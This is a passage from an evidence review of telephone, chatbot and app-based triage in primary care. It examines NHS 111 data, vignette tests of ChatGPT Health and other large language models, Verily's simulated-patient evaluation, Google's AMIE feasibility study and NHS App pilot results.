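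The trial's evidence on safety is reassuring but weak. Two independent adjudicators concluded that the eight deaths were unrelated to the trial group or its procedures, and emergency department attendance was about 3% in all three groups. But Campbell and colleagues did not design the trial to detect differences in safety. Their estimate of the odds of emergency admission after nurse triage ranges from 17% lower than with usual care to about double. Receptionists also excluded people who were seeking emergency care, could not speak English or had trouble communicating by telephone. These include some of the callers for whom telephone triage is riskiest.

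### NHS 111 in 2026

Across NHS 111 and the 999 emergency line, call handlers took a median of 320 seconds from the start of triage to the end of the advice in July 2026 (NHS Pathways, 2026). Many of the lay advisers on NHS 111 are probably new to the job. Union figures put staff turnover at Yorkshire's 111 service at 76% in the year to April 2024 (Layton, *NHS 111 call handlers leaving in large numbers*).

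NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) records 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026. A clinician or clinical adviser assessed 45% of the calls that went through triage. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026) gives a share of 45.5% for June. In more than half of triaged calls, therefore, software chose the disposition from answers typed in by a lay adviser. A trial of an AI system against NHS 111 would largely compare two pieces of software, though NHS 111 also has a person who can hear the caller and ask for help.

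NHS 111's lay advisers seem to discharge few callers without a clinician. In 2025/26, about 9% of dispositions, or 1.5 million, were self-care. In June 2026, clinicians recommended self-care to 14.4% of the callers they assessed. At that rate, clinicians would have accounted for about 1.1 million of the 2025/26 self-care dispositions, and only about 4% of calls without a clinician would have ended in self-care. This estimate is rough because it applies one month's rate to a different year.

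In 2025/26, 43% of the service's dispositions were to primary care, 12% to an ambulance and 7% to a hospital emergency department. The last two groups total 3.3 million callers, some of whom surely did not need that care. High totals could reflect too much caution or many sick callers, and NHS England doesn't check whether each disposition was right, so its figures can't give a rate of over-triage.

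Callers do not always follow the advice they are given. Fewer than half of those referred to primary care go there first, as the first section noted. In one study in the Huibers review, 32.8% of callers given self-care advice went to a primary care doctor anyway. NHS 111 can make its advice easier to follow by booking an appointment before the call ends, and did so for 21% of dispositions in 2025/26. When patients ignore the advice, its accuracy has little effect on what happens to them, whether it came from a nurse or a chatbot.

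### When clinicians disagree about the right answer

Most accuracy studies compare the triage decision with a clinician's opinion, called the reference or "gold standard". This works only if other clinicians would largely agree with that opinion.

*Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* describes a Belgian study in which physicians judged telephone operators' advice to be right in 71% of cases, not urgent enough in 12% and too urgent in 17%. An earlier Belgian study of a new French-language algorithm had reported 98% accuracy. Different triage methods and different ways of deciding what counts as correct may each explain part of that gap. The 71% figure doesn't establish who was right when an operator and a physician disagreed, and physicians can be wrong too. Derkx and colleagues found that GPs, like the triage staff, sometimes misjudged the answers to clinical questions.

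Agreement looks better when the case is tidy, as the written notes were for the nurse panel in the ALLMTS study. Raw agreement is also misleading when urgent cases are rare. Two clinicians who each labelled 5% of cases urgent completely at random would still agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always that the case was not urgent. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

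If the same two clinicians agreed on 95% of cases, their kappa would be only about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Errors in the reference also distort the score of whatever researchers test against it. If a panel sorts cases into urgent and not urgent and is right 90% of the time, a perfect system would score only 90% against it. A system that was also right 90% of the time, but made its errors independently of the panel, would score 82%. One that made exactly the same mistakes as the panel would score 100%. Software that scores slightly higher than nurses may therefore only resemble the panel more closely, which is quite likely if its developers trained it on similar clinicians' decisions.

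Using the patient's later outcome as the reference avoids some of this, but it can make a good decision look wrong. A nurse who sends a man with chest pain to hospital has made a good decision even if the pain turns out to be indigestion. The outcome also depends on what the patient did after the call.

No study design would fully solve this problem, but a sensible one would give nurses and software the same cases and ask several clinicians to judge the decisions without knowing who or what made them. Hiding the source is essential because reviewers tend to accept a machine's advice when they see it first. The researchers should also publish how often the judges disagreed, and accept more than one disposition where reasonable clinicians would differ. They should count missed emergencies separately, because the many easy cases would otherwise hide them in the overall results.

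### Compared with what?

Without triage software, a nurse who answers at once is only one of the alternatives a patient might get, though developers like to compare their software with a nurse.

NHS 111 answered calls after an average of 54 seconds in 2025/26, and callers abandoned 3% of calls. By July 2026, the average wait had risen to 80 seconds and the share of calls abandoned to 4.6%, according to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)* (2026). These waits are still short, but they cover only the time to reach a call handler, not any further wait for a clinician to ring back.

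GP surgeries can be harder to reach. Briah, in *16% of patients on NHS waiting list more than 12 months*, cites official survey figures from late 2025 showing that about 24% of people who tried to contact their surgery could not do so the same day. Those who do get through often speak first to a receptionist, who may decide how soon they see anyone. In the ESTEEM trial, receptionists handled the requests in the usual-care practices. Adding a clinician's call produced no clear safety benefit over this, though the trial was too small to rule one out.

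Patients can search the web without waiting, but they have to choose the search terms and decide which result applies. With no advice, they rely on the same unaided judgement. Calls to the Colorado centre showed that patients sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how urgent their symptoms are.

Whether software appears as safe as a nurse line can depend on whether the comparison includes callers who hang up before a nurse answers. For example, if 50 of 1,000 callers need urgent care and the nurses have a sensitivity of 90%, they miss 5 of the 50 when they answer every call. If 4.6% of callers hang up first and never seek help elsewhere, the number missed rises to about 7. Software that answered everyone would miss the same number with a sensitivity of 86%. This example overstates how many the nurse line misses, since many people who hang up will ring again, but the software's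 advantage grows as the line gets harder to reach.

Automated triage should be compared with whatever the same patient would otherwise have got at that hour. Software that replaces a staffed line has to match the nurses or call handlers on that line, including their ability to notice when someone sounds ill. A lower standard is defensible if the software only covers calls that nobody answers. But a system bought for that purpose can end up taking all calls, and managers may then cut the staffed line. Comparing the software with no advice would then no longer be valid, because the patients would have had a nurse without it.

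## How accurate is AI triage on invented cases?

Researchers usually test triage software on vignettes before patients use it. Doctors agree in advance on the right disposition for each case, so researchers can test several systems on the same cases and count how often each one's advice is too urgent or not urgent enough. Semigran and colleagues did this in 2015 with 23 online symptom checkers. Recent studies mostly test LLMs, and their main results range from alarming to reassuring. Much of the difference comes from which cases the researchers chose and how they asked the question. ALLMTS, for example, did far worse on other teams' vignettes than on notes written to fit its guidelines.

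### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service inside its public chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began work on the first independent safety test of the service, which they reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and the other with added measurements such as blood results and pulse.

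The researchers sent each of these 60 vignettes 16 times, for a total of 960 messages, each in a new conversation. They varied the patient's race and gender, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. They also varied whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transport, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

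The AI was asked to answer every message with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). Three physicians had used published guidelines to decide which letters were correct for each case, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They accepted only one letter for half the cases, and the results for that half were as follows.

| Right answer | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
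|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health correctly triaged 35% of the non-urgent (home-care) cases and 48% of the emergencies. It over-triaged the other 65% of non-urgent cases and under-triaged the other 52% of emergencies. The paper's abstract gives the 35% and 48% figures straight after mentioning dangerous failures, so a reader could easily mistake them for error rates.

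The 52% comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes). The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health repeatedly pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made no errors on ketoacidosis when given only the symptoms, but made five in 16 when also given the blood results.

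In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer questioned whether so few emergencies could support the paper's main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by adding four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of these tests. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 17% nor the original 52% is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers picked. The same reviewer noted that the 960 messages provide less evidence than they seem to, since changing the patient's race or gender hardly altered the answers.

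ChatGPT Health identified emergencies that had an unmistakable sign, but missed those in which the patient was getting worse without yet showing one. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%). They often identified that the patient was deteriorating badly, but assigned a less urgent level because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent. A written protocol can guard against this by treating an inhaler's failure to relieve symptoms as an emergency, whatever else the patient can still do.

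The 65% over-triage figure matters more for routine complaints. It comes from four scenarios: a sore throat with a mild fever, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health did best on the sore throat, where 13 of 32 answers were too urgent. In 31 of 32 answers, it told the patient with rectal bleeding to see a doctor. Most people who saw blood would probably want to see a doctor anyway, so some of this caution is hard to call a mistake.

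ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% of home-care cases when it had measurements such as blood results, and 95% when it didn't. The 95% is closer to the situation on a triage line, because someone who rings about a sore throat has no blood results to offer. Software that cautious would discharge almost nobody. The prompt may have pushed the answers towards caution, though, because it began by asking what "these results might mean" even when it included no results.

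Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating with each answer. The rating averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the link between confidence and correctness disappeared when they compared answers to the same case. A service could not have used that rating to decide which callers to pass to a nurse.

The remark playing down the symptoms made no significant difference in cases where only one letter was right. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring letters, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all the shifts (21 of 40) were towards less urgent care, and only three of the 480 borderline answers were less urgent than the physicians allowed.

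### Does the answer format cause the errors?

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter, to use only the information in the message, and to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer suggested letting it answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that letters made the scoring reproducible, and acknowledged that they had not tried other wordings. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real patients' messages are less clear than vignettes.

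Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer's suggestion on other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the only experiment in the paper's first version, from March 2026, they gave five models 17 scenarios, once with the exam-style instructions and once as plain messages in a patient's voice. Accuracy was 63.6% with the instructions and 70.1% without them.

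The most striking result came from the asthma case, where three models did far worse when they had to answer with a letter. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs, Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care in all 25 runs. Two of Anthropic's Claude models were right every time in both formats.

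That result is weaker evidence that the test created the error than it first appeared. LLMs drafted the 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, and some differed a good deal from the originals. In the new ketoacidosis scenario, for example, the patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, which makes the emergency much easier to recognise. The experiment also changed several things at once.

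In the revised paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 original vignettes through six models. They kept the medical facts the same and changed only the wording or the form of the answer. A second physician checked the patient-style rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had altered the facts or the urgency. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free-text answers, including their own, back into letters.

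| Message | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Own words | 80.6% | – |
| Patient-style rewrite | Own words | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free-text answers lost their advantage on the original cases. With patient-style messages, the model did best when it answered with a letter and worst when it answered in free text, and under-triage of emergencies was highest in free text. For every under-triaged emergency in free text, the model recommended being seen the same day. The LLM judges scored this as under-triage because the four-letter scale has no option between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". Of the free-text answers, 60% also made going to hospital depend on something the patient had to check or report.

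Whether same-day advice is good enough for the asthma patient depends on the time and on what is open. An appointment within the hour may be soon enough, but one at five o'clock may not be. Advice to "go to hospital if your breathing gets worse" also leaves the patient to judge his own breathing, which is what he wanted help with. In a real conversation, the software could ask a follow-up question and wait for the reply, but a test with one message and one answer cannot show whether it would.

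The experiment establishes that nobody should quote the 52% as a property of LLMs in general. It doesn't refute that figure for ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because OpenAI does not offer it in their region. In the original team's data, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same 60 vignettes in their basic form, about the same as the six general-purpose models.

The asthma failure also persisted. With the original prompt, the six models together under-triaged the case in 8 of 12 responses to the version that gave only symptoms, which is most like a message from a patient at home.

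In a further check, the remark that plays down symptoms looked more dangerous than it had with ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variants of the symptom-only emergencies. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in 8 of 8 variants without the remark, but in only 1 of 8 with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, with or without the remark. These are single runs of one case, but they suggest developers would have to test for this effect in every model they use.

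Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. A physician who did not know the LLM judges' scores reviewed a small sample of answers, deliberately weighted towards difficult ones. For 15 answers that needed a second look, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the original study's accepted range only six times.

### What gets lost between the patient and the model

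The rewritten messages still contained every relevant fact, but real patients leave things out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this matters by giving the cases to people instead of directly to a model. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions that influenced their choice.

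The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. The control group mostly used web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in under 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing dispositions and worse at naming conditions.

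The gap for dispositions, which is the one that matters for triage, is roughly 12 points, much smaller than the gap for conditions. This is partly because the models weren't very good at choosing dispositions even when given all the facts.

Bean and colleagues found that the right condition was first missed when participants described the problem. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and participants mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their score when given the full scenario.

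The larger loss came afterwards, when participants gave their final answers. Roughly two-thirds had a correct condition on their screen, but only about a third included one in their answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so participants had to pick from a short list with little to guide them. A triage system can avoid some of this loss by giving one clear disposition instead of a list of possible diseases.

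Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The models date from 2024, and the researchers collected the data between August and October of that year. Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues doubt that the people using them would necessarily do better too. Their results give that doubt some support. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the right disposition 65% of the time and Llama 3 49%, yet neither model's users differed significantly from the control group in the dispositions they chose.

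The study's findings apply less to software that leads the interview. Participants could start the conversation however they liked, and some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A triage system that works through its own questions should recover some of the missing facts. The participants also weren't ill, so they had no pain or worry to make them take the task seriously, but they could consult a written description, which a real patient lacks.

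In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary, Ranji concludes from this study and the ChatGPT Health test that patients should not yet use public LLMs for triage advice. That seems a little too strong. Participants who used an LLM chose a level of care about as well as those who used a search engine or their own knowledge, so telling them to avoid LLMs would not have improved their decisions. The evidence is a stronger reason not to replace a nurse line with a chatbot than to stop people from consulting one at home.

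### A simulated patient that answers questions

Verily, an American health technology company, tested its Personal Health Assistant on whole conversations. The assistant interviews adults about their symptoms through a mobile app, and the tested version ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Patwardhan (2026) describes the design for the company in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*.

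The team generated 800 invented cases from a published set of telephone protocols for nurses, then removed duplicates and two patients under 18, leaving 772. An LLM played each patient and revealed details only when the assistant asked for them. The assistant then recommended immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. Five physicians reviewed each case without seeing the recommendation. Their most common answer became the reference, with ties going to the more urgent level. The physicians saw the full case as well as the conversation, so any mistake the assistant made because it failed to ask an important question would count against it.

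| Physicians' answer | Assistant: immediate care | Assistant: non-urgent appointment | Assistant: self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (406 cases) | 378 | 27 | 1 |
| Non-urgent (305 cases) | 17 | 232 | 56 |
| Self-care (59 cases) | 0 | 23 | 36 |

Before the test, the team set limits of 5% for under-triage of urgent cases, 15% for under-triage of non-urgent cases and 30% for over-triage. The assistant exceeded the first two limits, under-triaging 6.9% of urgent cases and 18.4% of non-urgent ones. Its over-triage rate was 11.0%, well within the limit. Patwardhan concludes that the product needs more work and a trial with real users. The company deserves some credit for publishing its own product's failure, which also makes the result more believable.

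Verily's assistant and ChatGPT Health made opposite mistakes with mild complaints. ChatGPT Health sent most patients who only needed home care to a doctor, while Verily's assistant often told people who needed an appointment to look after themselves. Verily could have made its assistant more cautious, accepting more over-triage in exchange for fewer of these mistakes, because its over-triage rate was 11% and the limit was 30%.

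The assistant caught 93% of the urgent cases. The human averages for urgent callers in the Huibers review were lower, at 46% to 89%, but the comparison is weak because the cases and the way of judging them were so different. Many of Verily's urgent cases were also clear-cut. All five physicians agreed on 312 of the 406, and the assistant missed only three of those.

The simulated patient is the weakest part of the design because it may not behave like a person, although clinicians in earlier work found that its conversations stayed consistent with its cases. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with LLMs in place of the participants. The simulated users chose the right disposition 57% of the time, compared with 43% for people, and their scores predicted the human scores only weakly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users were either always right or always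 wrong, whereas people varied. Verily's figures therefore probably overstate its assistant's accuracy with real users, although the assistant asks more questions than the chatbots in that experiment had to.

### Sensitivity to wording that should not matter

Whether patients swear, joke, apologise for ringing or sound unsure should not change where triage sends them. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They collected 1,954 cases from online questions to doctors, cancer messages, clinical reasoning tests and dermatology exam material. An LLM rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more uncertain, which produced 6,232 versions in all. It changed the tone of only the online questions and cancer messages.

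Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions for a sample of the versions, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The reference answer was the majority answer of three physicians on the original wording.

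Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the case often made this worse. Under some rewrites, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B was less likely than several other models to recommend unnecessary care, but more likely to recommend self-management when the patient needed care. The comparison probably overstates the physicians' accuracy somewhat, since it measures them against a majority of physicians that may include their own vote.

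On the original wording, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians, at 91.7% compared with 90.5%. With a colourful tone, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, had the lowest accuracy to begin with but never lost more than 4 points, so high accuracy on the original wording did not guarantee that a model would stay accurate when the wording changed.

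Rewriting a case can accidentally change its medical meaning, and therefore the right answer. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. In these cases, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, the models still lost between 1 and 14 points, while the physicians gained slightly. The five models were all more than a year old when the benchmark appeared in September 2026, and newer ones may be steadier. None of the studies here tested a model released after spring 2026.

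A more worrying failure in the ChatGPT Health test involved the crisis-line alert, which is supposed to appear when a user may be suicidal. For a patient who had thought of a specific method, the alert appeared in all 16 conversations that gave only the symptoms, but in none when Ramaswamy and colleagues added vital signs and laboratory results. It never appeared for two other patients with an identified method, with or without these results. Safety features need to be tested with irrelevant details, just as the disposition does, and a fixed rule that detects certain words may be more dependable here than a model's judgement.

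Changing the patient's race or gender made no significant difference to ChatGPT Health's triage, but a harmful difference is still possible. For race, the results are consistent with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage.

### What a vignette can show about low-risk callers

Vignettes are good at exposing particular failures. A researcher can describe an asthma attack that is slowly getting worse, test a system on it a hundred times, and repeat the test after every update. A live service might not see such a patient for months, and its staff would learn of an error only if someone followed the patient up. A system that fails a vignette containing all the facts has a real problem, but passing shows only that it can judge those facts once it has them.

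Vignettes are less informative about low-risk complaints, because researchers have tested so few and because doctors disagree about them. In Verily's test, all five physicians agreed on 77% of the urgent cases and 30% of the non-urgent ones. The published totals imply that all five chose self-care in only 5 of the 59 self-care cases. Some of that disagreement arose because the team intentionally included borderline cases. Even so, a system's accuracy at recognising patients who can stay at home means little when experienced physicians so rarely agree on who those patients are.

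The right disposition can also depend on which local services are available. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, the notes behind the ChatGPT Health test, includes a 45-year-old whose left arm has twice gone numb for 15 minutes, which may be a warning of a stroke. The physicians accepted either an appointment within 24 to 48 hours or the emergency department, because the choice depends on whether a specialist clinic can see the patient by the next day. Unlike a triage line with a directory of local services, a chatbot answering a single message could not find that out.

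A test's mix of cases also differs from a service's mix of callers, which affects how often a self-care recommendation is wrong. Verily's assistant recommended self-care in 93 cases, and the physicians thought that 57 of those patients, or 61%, needed a clinician. However, over half the cases in the test were urgent and only 8% were suitable for self-care. Suppose instead that a line takes 1,000 calls, of which 50 are urgent, 350 need a non-urgent appointment and 600 need only self-care. With the same error rates, the assistant would recommend self-care to about 430 callers, and about 64 of them, or 15%, should have had an appointment. A different mix of callers would change the percentage again, so neither figure is a fixed property of the software.

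The same calculation gives roughly one urgent caller sent home in every 8,000 calls. This estimate is almost useless because it comes from a single test case. Yet it is the figure a service most needs before it discharges people automatically, and the only way to get it is to count the real callers who were told to stay at home and then became seriously ill.

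## What has happened when real patients used automated triage?

Most published results from live services concern access (how quickly and easily patients get through and are seen), and few concern safety (whether patients who needed urgent care got it in time). A service can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a practice told every patient to stay at home, its phone queue and waiting times would shrink, but some patients would come to serious harm. Alamoudi and colleagues report "scant evaluation of real-world outcomes" for AI triage in general practice and almost no data comparing safety between patient groups.

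The most closely monitored test took place in Boston, where a doctor observed every conversation. English services have reached many more patients, but their published results are mostly about access.

### A chatbot with a doctor watching

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is an LLM system from Google that interviews patients by text chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice in Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Google's parent company funded the study. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment they had already booked. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers so they could correct mistakes, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician due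 to see them received the transcript and a summary.

The clinic's staff had already triaged these patients and decided that none needed emergency care before the researchers invited them. The researchers also excluded anyone who was pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not have English as their primary language or had only a mobile phone to chat on. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 patients agreed by telephone to take part. Of those, 114 started a chat and 100 finished one. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, over half of whom were over 60.

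Of the 14 who started but did not finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and five ran into system failures. The other two had a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, which the researchers had meant to exclude. Both wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. A first-contact service would regularly see such patients and could not exclude them from its results.

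One of seven doctors watched each chat live through a shared screen, with their camera and microphone off. The doctors had instructions to stop a chat if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They did not stop any of the 100 chats.

The supervisors did speak up in three conversations. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's belief that a past operation was still in the future. A triage system must be able to check for red flags and give safety-netting advice by itself, as the first two supervisors did here. They may simply have been careful, but reporting zero safety stops makes AMIE seem less dependent on supervisors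 than it was. A supervisor also spoke to every patient afterwards and corrected any errors, so no patient had to rely only on what AMIE said.

A hundred chats are also too few to rule out rare but serious errors. If 3% of all chats needed to be stopped, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. At that rate, a service handling 10,000 chats a month would have 300 dangerous ones.

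No participant went from the chat to emergency care, which is the study's biggest gap for triage. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle that situation with real patients remains unstudied. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate AMIE's sensitivity for urgent illness. It also cannot show whether AMIE can safely discharge patients, because every participant already had an appointment.

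### How good were AMIE's diagnoses and plans?

Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the medical records and settled on a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%).

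For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement because no test had confirmed it. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these patients. Their illnesses may have been simpler, or the clinicians may have been influenced by AMIE's suggestions, which many of them had read before deciding. This influence is unlikely to explain the whole result, because accuracy remained high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

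AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. Three doctors then rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans for each case without knowing who had written them. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

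The comparison was uneven, since the clinicians could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. AMIE did well under those conditions. But a sample of 98 patients can miss a real difference in safety, so finding no significant difference does not establish that the plans were equally safe. The lower marks for practicality also matter for triage, because recommending unnecessary tests and visits creates much the same extra work as over-triage.

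AMIE's confidence rose as its conversations went on, whether or not it was right, and did not predict its accuracy. ChatGPT Health's confidence ratings on vignettes did not predict its accuracy either.

In 44 surveys, the clinicians had been able to read the transcript before the visit. They called it helpful for 75% of these visits and somewhat harmful for one, and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, they described spending less of the visit gathering facts and more of it checking them. In another 16 surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript, partly because staff had to email the transcripts by hand.

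Patients liked AMIE, and their attitudes to AI improved after using it. But fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved and what they thought of the system.

Halfway through the study, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow, so the results combine two versions. The study also had no comparison group. In Google's own summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) accept that the study cannot show whether patients fare better with AMIE than with usual care.

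The AMIE study is good evidence that an LLM can interview willing, pre-screened patients while a doctor watches. It does not show what would happen without a doctor watching, or if emergencies had not been screened out first.

### The NHS App pilot in Sussex

England is going ahead with a much larger project, an AI triage tool in the NHS App called "My NHS GP". Patients answer questions about their problem, and the tool adapts the questions to their answers and can request photos. The first trial took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients across four sites.

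NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* (July 2026) reports that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% while patient satisfaction held steady. The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all NHS App users by April 2028, though patients will still be able to contact their practice in other ways. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* adds that the 200,000 patients will be in London, a rather different population from that of the rural practice where the tool worked.

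The 29% figure measures a narrow access outcome. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the phone to the App, or whether the practice's total workload fell. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* reports that nobody has independently published the figure.

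A practice can have a shorter phone queue without having less work. Suppose 100 patients ring each morning, and 29 of them switch to the App. The queue is 29% shorter, but the practice still has 100 requests. If the App is so convenient that ten more people get in touch, the practice has 110. This possibility is worth taking seriously because telephone triage increased the total number of contacts in the ESTEEM trial. Patients may still be better off, because filling in a form at a convenient time is easier than waiting on hold.

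NHS England's announcement gives no safety outcome from the pilot. Patient satisfaction is a poor substitute, because a patient whom the tool wrongly reassured may still be satisfied when surveyed. In a Health Foundation survey that Pulse cites, only 49% of the public said they would be willing to use the tool.

### Does a clinician check every request in the App?

Official descriptions differ on whether a clinician reviews each case before the patient is told where to go. NHS England says that the tool "either directs" patients to the most appropriate service or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise care, which suggests that some patients are directed by the software alone. HTN, relaying details from the NHS Transformation Directorate, says that the tool writes a summary, a clinician reviews it, and the patient then hears about the next steps by phone or text message.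 In its plans for the App, the NHS says that AI-assisted triage "will include clinical review".

The Sussex pilot probably used prior review, because the directorate's description sets out the steps in order, while NHS England's announcement covers a £10 billion technology programme and gives the tool only a few sentences. Ragu Rajan, a senior partner at the practice, also says the tool has not replaced the doctors' judgement.

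What will happen nationally is less certain. "Will include clinical review" could mean that a clinician checks every request or only some of them. Emergencies must be exempt, since a tool that detects a possible heart attack should tell the patient to call an ambulance at once, before a doctor reads a summary. Most importantly, it is unclear whether a patient can be advised to stay at home or visit a pharmacy before a clinician has seen the request.

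If the NHS later allows the tool to work without a clinician's check, the Sussex results will not be evidence that this is safe, because clinicians in the pilot could correct the tool's mistakes before they reached patients. NHS England has not published how often they did so. That figure would be more useful than the length of the phone queue because it would show how often the check changed what patients received.

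### Bookings without staff at The Groves

Smart Triage, a British system made by Rapid Health, already does much of this work without staff. It asks patients a set of questions, assigns a level of urgency and offers appointments to match. The Groves Medical Centre, a GP practice in Surrey and south-west London, adopted it in October 2023. Unity Insights, an evaluation company, studied the results up to February 2024 with funding from Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional NHS body. Health Tech World's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times* (2024) gives the main findings.

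| Access at The Groves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a pre-bookable appointment | 11 days | 3 days |
| Requests that began by phone | 88% | 18% |
| Requests for a same-day appointment | over 62% | 19% |
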